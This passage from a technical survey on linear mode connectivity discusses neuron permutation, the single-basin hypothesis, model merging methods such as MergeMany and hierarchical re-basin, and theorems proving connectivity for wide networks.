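Variance collapse concerns the strength of the midpoint's signals. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, studied their content. A layer's features are the list of its activations for a given input. Zhou and colleagues found that when two networks are linearly connected, the features of a network between them point in nearly the same direction as the average of the two networks' features. They call this layerwise linear feature connectivity (LLFC) and define it by the condition

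c·f((1 − α)A + αB) = (1 − α)f(A) + αf(B)

for every layer and every α between 0 and 1. Here f(A) stands for the layer's features in network A, and c is a positive number that can differ between layers and values of α.

They tested fully connected, VGG and ResNet networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Some pairs of networks had shared the first part of training, and others were trained independently and then matched. In nearly every layer, the cosine similarity between the interpolated network's features and the average of the two endpoints' features was close to 1. The endpoints' features clearly differed, so this similarity did not come simply from averaging identical features. The similarity was much lower for independent networks that had not been matched.

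Applied to the last layer, LLFC limits the midpoint's error. If two networks each misclassify at most 5 percent of the pictures, both are right on at least 90 percent. On those pictures the correct class has the highest score in both networks, so it also has the highest average score, and the midpoint's error is at most 10 percent. The guarantee is useful only for accurate networks, since it allows the error to double.

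Under LLFC, variance need not collapse with depth. If c were 1 in every layer, matched neurons with a correlation of 0.4 would keep about 70 percent of their variance at every depth, instead of losing another 30 percent in each layer. Zhou and colleagues found that c was usually close to 1. If the signals in a deep midpoint network fade, either c grows with depth or the network's features no longer resemble the average of the two endpoint networks' features.

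Zhou and colleagues proved that two conditions together produce LLFC with c = 1. The first is that ReLU behaves like a linear function between the two networks:

relu((1 − α)z₁ + αz₂) = (1 − α)relu(z₁) + α·relu(z₂),

where z₁ and z₂ are the weighted sums of two matched neurons. This holds whenever z₁ and z₂ have the same sign. For 2 and 4, both sides equal 3 at the midpoint. For 2 and −2, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1.

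The second condition, commutativity, concerns the next layer's weights W and the features H that they act on:

W₁H₁ + W₂H₂ = W₁H₂ + W₂H₁.

In other words, exchanging the two networks' features does not change the total. To see why this matters, suppose the midpoint's features in one layer are already the average, ½(H₁ + H₂). The next layer multiplies them by the average weights:

½(W₁ + W₂) · ½(H₁ + H₂) = ¼(W₁H₁ + W₂H₂ + W₁H₂ + W₂H₁).

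By commutativity, the last two terms have the same sum as the first two, so the result is ½(W₁H₁ + W₂H₂), the average of the two networks' weighted sums. By the first condition, applying the ReLU to this average gives the average of the two networks' ReLU outputs. All the networks receive the same input, so the argument starts at the input and continues layer by layer.

Commutativity can also be written as (W₁ − W₂)(H₁ − H₂) = 0, which helps explain why both kinds of matching work. Weight matching shrinks the first factor, and activation matching shrinks the second. Neither factor has to reach zero, because the product vanishes if the weights differ only in directions in which the features agree. In connected networks, Zhou and colleagues found that the two sides of the commutativity condition were nearly equal even though the weights and features differed considerably. This fits the later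 finding that weight matching removes barriers while leaving the networks far apart.

The theorem does not explain why training and matching produce networks that commute. Midpoints can also perform well without commutativity. Ito and colleagues found that commutativity fails in very wide networks whose neurons have not been reordered, and that the midpoints of these networks instead act like ensembles with weakened signals. All of Zhou and colleagues' evidence comes from image classifiers.

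### A small peak near each end

The midpoint is usually the worst network on the line, but the best is not always an endpoint. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) reported in *BUMP* ("Brief Unexpected Mid-Interpolation Peak") that test accuracy rises slightly near both ends of the line between aligned networks before it drops toward the middle. In the widest networks they measured in detail, the gain appears when about 10 percent of the weight mixture comes from the network at the far end.

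They trained 100 ResNet-20 networks with layer normalization on CIFAR-10 at each of three widths, and 50 at each width on CIFAR-100. They then paired the networks and aligned each pair by weight matching. They used the training data to choose one mixing fraction for each width, to avoid picking the best point on the test data. The average changes in test accuracy, in percentage points, were as follows.

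| Width | CIFAR-10, aligned | CIFAR-10, not aligned | CIFAR-100, aligned | CIFAR-100, not aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | +0.05 | −0.04 | +0.20 | +0.09 |
| 8 times | +0.12 | −0.04 | +0.23 | −0.04 |
| 16 times | +0.18 | −0.07 | +0.32 | −0.01 |

A gain of 0.18 points is 18 images out of 10,000. The gain was negligible at the standard and double widths, where barriers remain large after matching, and it was smaller at 32 times the standard width than at 16 times. Alignment mattered less in a small convolutional network without skip connections, where the gains were below 0.1 points with or without it.

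Less accurate networks gain more from averaging. At 16 times the standard width on CIFAR-10, the gain was 0.73 points after 60 of the 250 training epochs. It was about 1.5 points when Kiss and colleagues deleted 95 percent of the weights in fully trained networks, which lowered their accuracy from about 94.5 to 74.6 percent. *Linear Weight Interpolation Leads to Transient Performance Gains* describes a related effect in copies of one network trained with different SGD noise. Interpolating between the copies gave significantly better networks, but further training undid the improvement.

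The cause of the peaks is unknown. Kiss and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations:

- Moving the same distance in a random direction did not improve accuracy.
- Moving toward a version of the other network with half of its weight differences reversed at random made accuracy slightly worse.
- Adding suitable random noise to the final scores did not help.

The direction toward a trained and aligned network therefore seems to matter, but the improved network does not simply copy the other network's answers. At 16 times the standard width, it corrected about 60 of the nearer network's mistakes and introduced about 40 new ones. Its corrections matched the other network's top answer in 41 cases, about as often as they matched that of a third, unrelated network (39 cases). Kiss and colleagues suggest that the other network acts as "informed" regularization, a mild constraint that improves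 performance on new data, but they did not test this.

Barriers measured only at the midpoint remain valid despite the peaks, because the highest loss still tends to occur near there. But a midpoint measurement misses the peaks, and the barrier slightly understates how far the worst network on the line falls below the best one. When averaging two networks for the highest accuracy, it therefore helps to test several mixing fractions, including small ones.

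## Evidence for more than one basin (2022–2026)

Matching neurons has lowered the barrier between many pairs of networks, sometimes to zero, but the single-basin hypothesis is a broader claim. It would be wrong if training often produced solutions that no reordering of neurons connects. Its strong version would also be wrong if the reorderings that connect separate pairs could not be combined to connect a whole group of networks. Since 2022, researchers have found inconclusive evidence of both problems.

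### A pair that no permutation connects

Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two tiny networks that classify points perfectly, but no permutation of their neurons makes them linearly mode connected. The points (x₁, x₂) lie in a square where both coordinates run from −1 to 1. A point is positive if x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0, which is true for a quarter of the square. Each network has two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons and predicts "positive" when its output is at least zero.

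The first layer of network A computes

h₁ = relu(1 − x₁) = 1 − x₁ and h₂ = relu(−x₂).

The ReLU has no effect on h₁ because x₁ never exceeds 1. The second layer computes

relu(1 − h₁) = relu(x₁) and relu(h₂) = relu(−x₂),

and the output is minus the sum of the two:

f(x) = −relu(x₁) − relu(−x₂).

This is zero in the positive quarter and negative everywhere else.

Network A cuts off x₂ in the first layer and x₁ in the second, and network B does the reverse. B's first layer computes h₁ = relu(x₁) and h₂ = relu(1 + x₂) = 1 + x₂. Its second layer computes relu(h₁) = relu(x₁) and relu(1 − h₂) = relu(−x₂), so its output is the same as A's.

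In the first layer, A's weights are −1 and −1 and B's are 1 and 1, so they average to zero. Only the averaged biases remain, and both neurons output ½ for every point. The second-layer weights cancel in the same way, again leaving two outputs of ½. The midpoint network therefore outputs −½ − ½ = −1 everywhere and gets every point in the positive quarter wrong.

Two layers of two neurons have only four possible orderings, and all of them fail:

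| Neurons of B swapped in | Output of the midpoint network | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Neither layer | −1 | misses the positive quarter |
| Second layer only | −1 | misses the positive quarter |
| First layer only | −relu(x₁ − x₂) | accepts a quarter of the square wrongly |
| Both layers | −relu(x₁ − x₂) | accepts a quarter of the square wrongly |

Swapping both layers makes B identical to A except for the weights on the inputs. That difference is enough to cause the barrier, because each averaged neuron mixes x₁ with x₂, and the order of the inputs is fixed.

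A permutation can reorder the neurons within a layer, but it can't move computation from one layer to another. Ainsworth and colleagues expected the same construction to work in larger networks, for example in ResNets where different layers do nothing. They concluded that the conjecture depends heavily on its restriction to SGD solutions. If two networks can split the same function across their layers in different ways, the single-basin conjecture can hold only if SGD tends to find solutions that split it in compatible ways. They left open how SGD would do this.

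### How SGD chooses between equivalent solutions

In a much simpler setting, SGD does settle on particular ways of splitting a function between layers. In *Learning the identity* (2026), Arditi, Xie and colleagues trained networks without activation functions to reproduce their input, using noisy labels. The smallest of these networks computes w₂w₁x, so every pair of weights with w₂w₁ = 1 is equally good on average. SGD quickly reached this curve, then drifted along it until it settled at w₁ = w₂ = 1 or w₁ = w₂ = −1.

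Arditi and colleagues explain the drift by the noise in the batches. Even where the average slope of the loss is zero, the slope on a single batch is not. On the curve, the average squared slope for one example is

4(w₁² + 1/w₁²),

which is 8 at w₁ = 1 or −1 and 17 at w₁ = 2. Because SGD takes steps of finite size, it behaves approximately as if the loss included a small penalty proportional to this quantity. The penalty is lowest at the two points where SGD settled.

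So SGD can narrow an infinite set of equivalent solutions down to a few, as the single-basin hypothesis requires, but the few that remain in this example are not linearly connected. The straight line from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) passes through (0, 0), where the network outputs zero and the expected loss is 2 instead of 1. Permutation cannot remove this barrier because each layer has only one neuron. In networks with 16 dimensions and equal noise in all of them, SGD converged to a first layer that was close to a pure rotation or reflection, but which one depended on the run. Adding weight decay brought the runs close to a common solution. Linear networks have more symmetries of this kind than ReLU networks, so these results are only a rough guide to practical models.

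### Text classifiers that generalize differently

The first strong evidence of separate basins in practical models came from language models. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied copies of BERT fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. The copies differed only in the fine-tuning seed, which set the data order and the initial weights of the final classification layer. Image classifiers fine-tuned from a common start had usually stayed linearly connected, but some pairs of these text classifiers had high barriers between them.

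One of the tasks, MNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", but "The dog was scared by the cat" does not. A model that only checks whether the sentences share the same words would accept both. This shortcut often works on ordinary test data, so Juneja and colleagues also used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to make such shortcuts fail.

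"Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies" (2022) takes the five models that did best on the word-overlap part of HANS and the five that did worst, and measures the loss on ordinary MNLI data along the lines between them. Good models were connected to good models and poor ones to poor ones, but barriers separated the two groups, even though the models perform similarly on ordinary data.

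Juneja and colleagues sorted all the models into groups using the convexity gap, a stricter measure than the usual barrier. The convexity gap is the highest barrier on any part of the line between two models. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points on the line is 0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5. The ordinary barrier is zero because the loss never rises above the endpoints, but the convexity gap is 0.2 because the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.4 between the two low points.

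Grouping the MNLI models by this measure gave two clusters. Models in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure but tended to use shortcuts based on it, such as accepting any complete phrase from the original sentence. Models in the smaller cluster treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words. A model's position relative to the two clusters predicted its HANS accuracy much better than the sharpness of its minimum did. Juneja and colleagues also found two clusters on QQP, a task of recognizing duplicate questions, which predicted how well a model handled reordered words. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, models outside the main group were extremely rare.

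More training did not generally merge the clusters. On QQP, models near the center of either cluster moved closer to that center as training continued, but some shortcut models near the boundary drifted toward the better cluster.

The link between basin and strategy is imperfect. Models near the boundary behave a little like those on the other side, and the clusters also differ somewhat in accuracy on ordinary data. But only the seed determined which cluster a model joined, so the MNLI and QQP results challenge the idea of a single basin more directly than an artificial example like networks A and B.

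### Networks that rely on different cues

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) deliberately created different strategies for classifying images. They added a 3-by-3-pixel box to CIFAR-10 images, with its position depending on the correct class. A network can then classify an image by looking at the object or by locating the box. Networks usually learn to use the box because it is easier.

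Lubana and colleagues trained some ResNet-18 networks on images with boxes and others on images without them. They tested the networks on images where the box was missing, in a random place, or combined with an object from another class. The networks trained without boxes ignored them, while the others relied on them heavily. Loss stayed low along a curved path between the two kinds of network, but not along a straight line, even after activation matching.

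They also trained networks on images with boxes and fine-tuned them on clean images. With small or medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two networks, and the fine-tuned network no longer relied on the box. When every original training image contained a box, a barrier appeared even with a small learning rate, since the network had learned nothing else it could reuse.

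This suggested a way to remove an unwanted cue. Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned networks with two extra terms in the loss. One rewards a barrier between the new network and the old one, up to a fixed height. The other makes the network's internal responses to images with and without the box more similar. The table shows test accuracy in percent, after fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images, for networks whose original training data had boxes in 60 percent of the images. In the last column, a high number means the network classifies images by the box rather than the object.

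| Fine-tuning method | No box | Correct box | Box in random place | Correct box, wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Ordinary, small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| With the two extra terms | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network recognized objects fairly well but still relied on the box whenever there was one. The new method almost completely removed this reliance and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than two points. It worked less well on CIFAR-100, where accuracy still fell from 42.7 to 36.4 percent when the boxes were random. Both extra terms were important, so the barrier alone does not explain the method's success.

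### Different strategies or just a missed permutation?

These experiments raise two easily confused questions: whether a barrier shows that two networks use different strategies, and whether a better permutation would have removed it.

Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both unaffected. They conjectured that two networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if they cannot be linearly connected, even after allowing for the symmetries of the architecture. They showed that this holds for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data.

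Ainsworth and colleagues' networks A and B are a problem for the general version of the conjecture. They give the same output at every point of the square, so no change to the input within it can distinguish them, but no permutation connects them. The conjecture can hold only if it is limited to networks that SGD finds, or if moving computation between layers also counts as a symmetry. A barrier is therefore a useful warning that two networks may behave differently on unusual data, but not proof that they do. The absence of a barrier does not prove that their strategies are the same either, because, as Lubana and colleagues point out, any two solutions of a purely linear model are connected, whatever features they use.

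Juneja and colleagues applied the methods from *Git Re-Basin* to the neurons within each attention head of their BERT models. The best matching they found left every neuron in its original position. This is plausible because all the models started from the same pretrained weights, and fine-tuning was unlikely to reorder their neurons. The researchers concluded that the basins are probably separate even when permutations are allowed, but acknowledged that they could have missed a better permutation.

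Lubana and colleagues' check is less convincing, because two ResNets of ordinary width often still have a loss barrier between them after their neurons are matched, even when both learned the same task from the same data. The two networks in each of Lubana and colleagues' pairs were also trained on different data. Networks trained with SGD on images with boxes almost always learn to rely on the box, so a network that ignores boxes is not a typical result of that training, and the single-basin hypothesis does not apply to it.

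The BERT clusters are harder to dismiss because the hypothesis allows rare exceptions, which may include the grammar task, but probably not a whole cluster that training reaches regularly. Its defenders could still argue that BERT is too narrow for the hypothesis to apply, or that the hypothesis was meant for training from random weights. Juneja and colleagues suspected that image classification is the special case. Image classifiers can do well by combining local textures, while understanding a sentence depends on its overall structure, which may leave more room for distinct strategies.

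### Aligning three networks

Most tests of the hypothesis compare two networks at a time, so they can only support weak connectivity, in which each pair has a permutation of its own. Strong connectivity requires one ordering per network that works for the whole group. A small example shows why this is harder. Suppose networks A, B and C have two hidden neurons each, and two numbers describe each neuron:

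| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0) | (−5, 0) |
| B | (1, 5) | (−1, −5) |
| C | (1, −5) | (−1, 5) |

The score of a match is the sum of the inner products of the paired neurons, as in weight matching. Matching B to A in the order shown scores 5 + 5 = 10, and swapping B's neurons gives −10, so B should stay as it is. The same is true of C. But B and C in these orders score −24 − 24 = −48 with each other. Swapping C's neurons would raise this to 48 but lower C's score with A to −10. If all three keep the order shown, averaging neuron 1 of B with neuron 1 of C gives (1, 0), because the large second numbers cancel.

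Sharma and colleagues tested this by independently training three networks, aligning two of them to the third, and measuring the barrier between those two. For VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, this barrier fell as the networks got wider but remained much higher than the barrier after aligning the two networks directly. The direct and indirect permutations also shared few neuron assignments, and greater width did not make them more alike.

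Sharma and colleagues regard this as the first evidence that strong connectivity may hold in sufficiently wide networks. The evidence is fairly weak, because barriers between very wide networks can be small without any reordering, and part of the decline may therefore be unrelated to a shared ordering. At the widths they tested, the permutations they found did not put all three networks in one basin. They never matched all three networks jointly, so better permutations may exist.

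Even strong connectivity would not make the region between the networks convex, because it concerns only the lines between pairs. The average of three networks lies inside the triangle they form, not on any of those lines. Juneja and colleagues plotted the loss on such triangles and found a small bump in the middle even when all three BERT models came from the same cluster.

### One permutation along training and pruning

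A permutation found for one pair of networks works for many related pairs. Sharma and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks from different seeds and saved their weights throughout training. They found a permutation that matched the finished networks and applied it to the saved versions. With this permutation, the error barrier was between 3 and 8 percentage points at every stage of training, compared with about 70 points between the finished networks without it.

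This also shows that a search can fail even when a good permutation exists. Weight matching applied directly to the saved versions failed until about epoch 80 of 150, although the permutation from the end of training connected them well. Ainsworth and colleagues had also reported failures for networks early in training. At least for these networks, weight matching missed a good permutation, probably because it relies on large weights, which take time to develop. Activation matching could find a working permutation earlier in training.

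The permutation also aligned networks it was not fitted to. Sharma and colleagues split each network into copies partway through training, as in instability analysis. From about epoch 5, when copies of the same network began to stay linearly connected, the original permutation also aligned the copies of one network with those of the other.

Sharma and colleagues found the same result when they applied iterative magnitude pruning to two independently trained networks. The permutation that matched the full networks also matched the pruned ones, and did so better than a permutation computed from the pruned networks themselves. They also used the permutation to transfer a pruning pattern. They took the list of surviving weights from one network, applied it to the reordered second network, reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training, and retrained. The second network reached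 full accuracy with as little as 7 percent of its weights. Without the permutation, the transferred pattern failed at every level of pruning.

Sharma and colleagues call this simultaneous weak connectivity, because one permutation connects two sequences of networks at every step. The result suggests that the matched neurons have related roles, since a permutation that just happened to lower the loss at one midpoint would be unlikely to transfer a pruning pattern. But it covers only two training runs at a time and provides little evidence about a third.

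Matching can also fail under training settings that keep copies of one network linearly connected. With a learning rate of 0.001, two VGG-16 networks trained from the same initial weights with different batch orders were linearly connected, but neither matching method could connect networks trained from different initial weights. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight decay, networks that shared initial weights were not linearly connected, but activation matching connected independent networks. Evidence that a network is stable to SGD noise therefore cannot replace a test with different initial weights.

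### Merging more than two networks

Ainsworth and colleagues had already tried to merge larger groups with a method called MergeMany. It takes the networks in turn, reorders each one to match the average of the others, and continues until nothing changes. Then it averages them all. They used it on five fully connected networks trained on MNIST:

| | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy (%) |
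|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate networks | 0.0000 | 0.111 to 0.153 | 98.5 to 98.7 |
| Merged network | 0.0141 | 0.073 | 98.3 |

The merged network had a test loss 43 percent below the average of the five networks, but it was slightly less accurate than any of them. In another test, merging 32 networks, each trained on a random half of MNIST, produced a network whose predicted probabilities were about as reliable as those of an ensemble, which needs 32 times the memory and computation. These results give some support to strong connectivity, but MNIST is so easy that barriers between shallow networks are low to begin with.

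MergeMany did much worse on a harder task. In *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin*, Franke, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) trained 1,600 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and merged them in groups of four and eight. MergeMany lost accuracy with four networks and far more with eight. Franke and colleagues attribute this loss to its first steps, which align a network to the average of others that are not yet aligned with one another. Such an average is a poor target because it usually lies on a barrier.

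Their alternative merges the networks in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on. For four networks, it produces

½(A + B′) and ½(C + D′), and then ¼(A + B′ + C′ + D″),

where each prime marks a reordering. The final network is thus an ordinary average in which every network has a single ordering, as strong connectivity requires. This was clearly more accurate than MergeMany, and its accuracy hardly fell between groups of four and eight. It still did not match the original networks, and Franke and colleagues could not reproduce the zero barrier that Ainsworth and colleagues had reported even for pairs. One possible reason is that they measured accuracy, while the reported zero barriers were in loss. The five merged MNIST networks show that a merged network can improve in loss while becoming less accurate.

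A more direct approach finds all the orderings together. In the example with three networks, following the best matches from B to A, from A to C and from C back to B maps neuron 1 of B to neuron 2 of B. Pairwise matching allows such contradictions because it solves each pair separately. *C²M³* (2024), a method for merging many networks, prevents them by giving each network a single permutation into a common ordering. It maps B to C through this ordering, so any round trip returns every neuron to its own place. Crisostomi describes the common ordering as a meeting point that favors no single network, whereas aligning everything to A makes the result depend on the choice of A. However, consistency alone does not lower the loss, since even random permutations into a common ordering are consistent. The barriers between the aligned networks therefore still have to be measured.

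## What has been proved (2021–2026)

Experiments cannot rule out that a better permutation exists. Proofs can settle such questions, but so far only for much simpler networks. The theorems on linear connectivity give conditions under which some permutation removes the barrier on the straight line between two networks. Other theorems cover a wider range of networks but show only that some low-loss path exists, not necessarily a straight one.

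### One hidden layer at random initialization

Entezari and colleagues published the first theorem on straight lines together with their conjecture. It covers networks with d inputs, one hidden layer of h ReLU neurons and no biases,

f(x) = vᵀ relu(Ux),

before any training. The entries of U are random numbers between −1/√d and 1/√d, and those of v are random numbers between −1/√h and 1/√h. Take two such networks and any input of length √d. With high probability, some reordering of the second network's neurons brings the output of every network on the line close to the weighted average of the two original outputs. The error is of order h^(−1/(2d+4)), ignoring logarithmic factors.

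This holds because each neuron's incoming weights are a point in a d-dimensional cube, and both networks fill the cube more densely as h grows. Nearly every neuron then has a close partner in the other network, and averaging their incoming weights changes little. The partners' outgoing weights can differ, because the output is linear in those weights. If the hidden layers respond alike, averaging the outgoing weights averages the outputs.

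The permutation is essential here. By a rough calculation, the outputs have a standard deviation of about 0.24 at any width. Without the permutation, the typical error at the midpoint would be about 0.11, and extra width would not reduce it.

But the bound shrinks slowly as the network gets wider. Halving it requires 2^(2d+4) times the width, where d is the number of inputs. For d = 10, that is about 17 million times the width, and the factor h^(−1/24) is 0.75 at 1,024 neurons and reaches 0.1 only at 10²⁴ neurons. The bound shrinks even more slowly with more inputs, and an MNIST image has 784. The true error may shrink faster, since this is only an upper bound.

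The theorem has little bearing on trained networks because it relies on the neurons being independent of one another. Training ends this independence, since every neuron's update depends on the error of the whole network. Entezari and colleagues thought a more involved proof might cover the "neural tangent kernel" regime, in which the weights of a very wide network barely move during training, but they left this for later work.

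### Matching as optimal transport

In *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*, Ferbach, Goujaud and colleagues (2023) extended the crowding argument to trained networks with one hidden layer. Optimal transport is the study of how to move one distribution of material into the shape of another with the least work. If both distributions consist of the same number of equal grains, this becomes the linear assignment problem that matching algorithms solve. Here each grain is a neuron whose weights give its position, and the work required by the best matching, known as the Wasserstein distance, measures how far apart the two layers are.

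Mathematicians already knew how the distance between matched points shrinks as the number of points grows. For two random samples of m points from the same distribution in n dimensions, this distance is typically about m^(−1/n), at least when n is 5 or more. The spacing of an even grid shrinks at the same rate. A grid with a spacing of 1/10 takes 100 points in a unit square and 10¹⁰ in a ten-dimensional unit cube.

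To apply this to trained networks, Ferbach and colleagues needed the neurons to remain nearly independent during training. They used the mean-field limit, in which the network's output is an average over its N neurons:

f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x).

Each neuron contributes only a tiny share of the output, so the other neurons affect its training only through their average. When N is large and the steps are small, this average hardly depends on the seed. The neurons then move almost independently, like particles under a common force, and a differential equation describes how their distribution changes. Two training runs therefore end with nearly independent samples from the same distribution.

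The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The activation σ is bounded and changes at a limited rate. Sigmoid functions qualify, but ReLU does not, although Ferbach and colleagues mention a weaker condition that could replace boundedness.
- The data and the initial weights are bounded, and the initial weights of different neurons are independent.
- Both networks start from the same distribution of weights and train for the same total time, which is the sum of the step sizes.
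- The network is wide enough, and the steps are small enough for that width.

For any tolerance and any probability below 1, there is then a sufficient width. At that width, with at least the chosen probability, some permutation keeps the output at every point on the line within the tolerance of the weighted average of the two networks' outputs, for almost every input. Under squared error, this makes the barrier as small as desired.

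This result is closer to the conjecture than the 2021 theorem is, because it applies to networks trained with SGD. The argument also suggests strong connectivity, although the theorem covers only pairs. If every network is matched to one reference set of neurons, the distance between any two networks is at most twice the largest distance from any network to the reference.

However, in this limit the two networks also compute almost the same function, since each output is an average over a large sample from the same distribution. The networks that Jordan trained on CIFAR-10 made different predictions on individual images, so the limit does not describe them well. The theorem also applies at any stopping time, even if both networks still have a high loss.

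### Deep networks with independent weights

For deeper networks, Ferbach and colleagues assumed independence instead of deriving it from training. In their basic theorem, the weights are random Gaussian numbers, as at initialization. The activation may be ReLU, and the loss must be convex in the network's output and change at a limited rate. If the layers are wide enough for a precision ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ some permutation keeps the barrier below

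4√k · ε/δ²,

where k is the number of outputs.

The proof proceeds layer by layer from input to output. If the neurons of one layer respond similarly in both networks and in every network between them, the next layer receives nearly the same inputs in all of these networks. Matching its incoming weights then makes its responses similar too. The errors grow from layer to layer, and wider layers are needed to offset them.

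The required width of each layer depends exponentially on that of the layer before it:

width of layer ℓ ≈ (constant/ε)^(width required of layer ℓ − 1).

With one hidden layer and d inputs, the width required for error ε is about ε^(−d), down from ε^(−(2d+4)) in the 2021 theorem. With ten inputs, halving the error takes 1,024 times the width instead of about 17 million times. Networks with two hidden layers need far more neurons. If ε is ½ and the constants are 1, a network with ten inputs needs 1,024 neurons in the first hidden layer and 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, in the second.

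The exponent contains the required width of the previous layer, not its actual width. If it contained the actual width, widening one layer would raise the requirement for the next, and no network with equally wide layers could qualify. Ferbach and colleagues avoided this by sorting each layer's neurons into groups with nearly equal responses, so the next layer effectively receives one input per group, however many neurons each group contains.

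They also proved that random layers cannot be matched at a faster rate. If the incoming weights are spread over all n dimensions and the data varies in all of them, the expected squared difference between the two layers' weighted sums is at least a constant times m^(−2/n) for m neurons, even with the best permutation. This doesn't show that narrower networks must have a loss barrier, because the bound applies only to the mismatch between neurons. Permutations learned by minimizing the midpoint loss can nearly remove a barrier without pairing similar neurons.

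At practical widths, untrained networks do have barriers. Ferbach and colleagues note that in Ainsworth and colleagues' experiments, matched networks were not linearly connected at initialization and became so only after enough training. Training must therefore have an effect that is not covered by the theorem for random weights.

### Why the dimension of the weights matters

Ferbach and colleagues suggest that training concentrates the weights near a lower-dimensional space. If a layer's incoming weights mostly vary in k directions, the exponent falls from the previous layer's required width to k, at least until the layer is so wide that the small variations in other directions start to matter. The required width then grows more slowly from layer to layer. It stops growing if k stays fixed and a certain constant in the proof stays bounded, but they had to assume that the constant stays bounded.

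They tested the idea on networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, trained on MNIST with a range of learning rates. To estimate the dimension, they used the formula

dimension = (sum of the λᵢ)² / (sum of the λᵢ²),

where the λᵢ are the strengths of the variation in different directions. Ten equal strengths give a dimension of 10, while one very large strength gives a dimension close to 1. Higher dimensions generally went with poorer connectivity, though the relationship was less clear at the highest learning rate. Results with the Adam optimizer were less clear as well, and they did not report them.

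The theory also led to a new version of weight matching, which counts a difference between weights only to the extent that it changes the neurons' weighted sums on real data. Ordinary weight matching counts all differences equally. In these experiments, the new version consistently beat ordinary layer-by-layer weight matching.

### Students of a common teacher

Zhan and colleagues proved a much faster rate for ReLU networks with one hidden layer in a teacher–student setup, where "student" networks learn to reproduce the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network. As the students get wider, the barrier after permutation shows double descent, and for large widths m it falls to zero at a rate of m^(−1/2), regardless of the number of inputs.

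The table compares the rates for one hidden layer. The rates leave out constants, so they show how quickly extra width helps but not how wide a network must be.

| Setting | Rate for width h and d inputs | Extra width needed to halve the bound for d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights (Entezari and colleagues) | h^(−1/(2d+4)) | 17 million times |
| Random weights (Ferbach and colleagues) | h^(−1/d) | 1,024 times |
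| Students of a teacher (Zhan and colleagues) | h^(−1/2) | 4 times |

The rate is probably faster because the students' neurons learn the directions of the teacher's neurons, so they do not have to cover the whole weight space before they have close matches in the other network. This would fit the idea that the dimension of the weights determines the required width. Zhan and colleagues also observed that the sparsity of the solutions changes sharply as the learning rate increases, and studied how this affects the remaining barrier. Their experiments on MNIST and with more complex networks showed a similar trend, but the theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer and data generated by a teacher network.

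### Connection by any path

Theorems about curved paths often concern sublevel sets. The sublevel set for a loss c contains all weights whose loss is at most c. If it is connected for every c, any two networks can be joined by a path on which the loss never exceeds the higher of their two losses. According to *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Quynh Nguyen proved in 2019 that every sublevel set is connected for deep networks that use piecewise linear activations, such as leaky ReLU, and whose layers do not widen after the first hidden layer. The 2019 proof required more than 2N neurons in that layer for N training examples, and Nguyen lowered the requirement to N + 1 in 2021.

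A layer with at least as many neurons as there are examples can generally give the examples linearly independent responses, so the weights after it can produce any desired outputs. For MNIST, this means about 60,000 neurons, far fewer than the theorems for random deep networks require. Nguyen's result requires no permutation or assumption about training, but the path need not be straight.

In 2019, Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues proved that a low-loss path made of straight segments connects two ReLU networks if both are "dropout stable", meaning that they still work when some of their neurons are switched off and the rest are scaled up. This condition can be checked on trained networks. The spare neurons in one network leave room to build the other. In 2020, Alexander Shevchenko and Marco Mondelli proved that SGD solutions become more dropout stable as networks get wider, including in the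 mean-field setting that Ferbach and colleagues later used to study straight paths.

In deep linear networks, permutations can be necessary to connect two solutions, even by a curved path. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* considers networks without activation functions, made of l square weight matrices, and data that requires their product to equal a fixed invertible matrix. Every weight matrix in a perfect solution must then be invertible, so its determinant is nonzero and cannot change sign along a continuous path of perfect solutions. The first l − 1 determinants can each have either sign, and together they fix the sign of the last, so the perfect solutions form 2^(l−1) separate pieces at any width. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer reverses the signs of the determinants of the weight matrices on either side. With at least two neurons per layer, suitable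 permutations can therefore bring any two perfect solutions into the same piece.

For example, take two linear networks with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, whose task is to reproduce the input. In network A, both weight matrices are the identity. In network B, both are

diag(1, −1),

the matrix that reverses the sign of the second coordinate. Reversing it twice restores the input, so B is perfect too. The determinants of the first layers are 1 and −1, so no path of perfect solutions joins A and B. Swapping B's neurons turns its first layer into a rotation by 90 degrees and its second layer into the opposite rotation. Gradually rotating A's first layer by 90 degrees, and its second layer by the same angle in the opposite direction, then leads to the reordered B without any error.

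The straight line from A to the reordered B still has a barrier, because the network at the midpoint outputs only half of its input. Without reordering, the network at the midpoint loses the second coordinate completely. These are the only two orderings, so A and B are connected up to permutation, but not linearly.

Skip connections can also join separate pieces of the solution set. In a three-layer linear network with one neuron per layer, the perfect solutions form four pieces. Adding a skip connection creates extra solutions that link two of these pieces, which leaves three.

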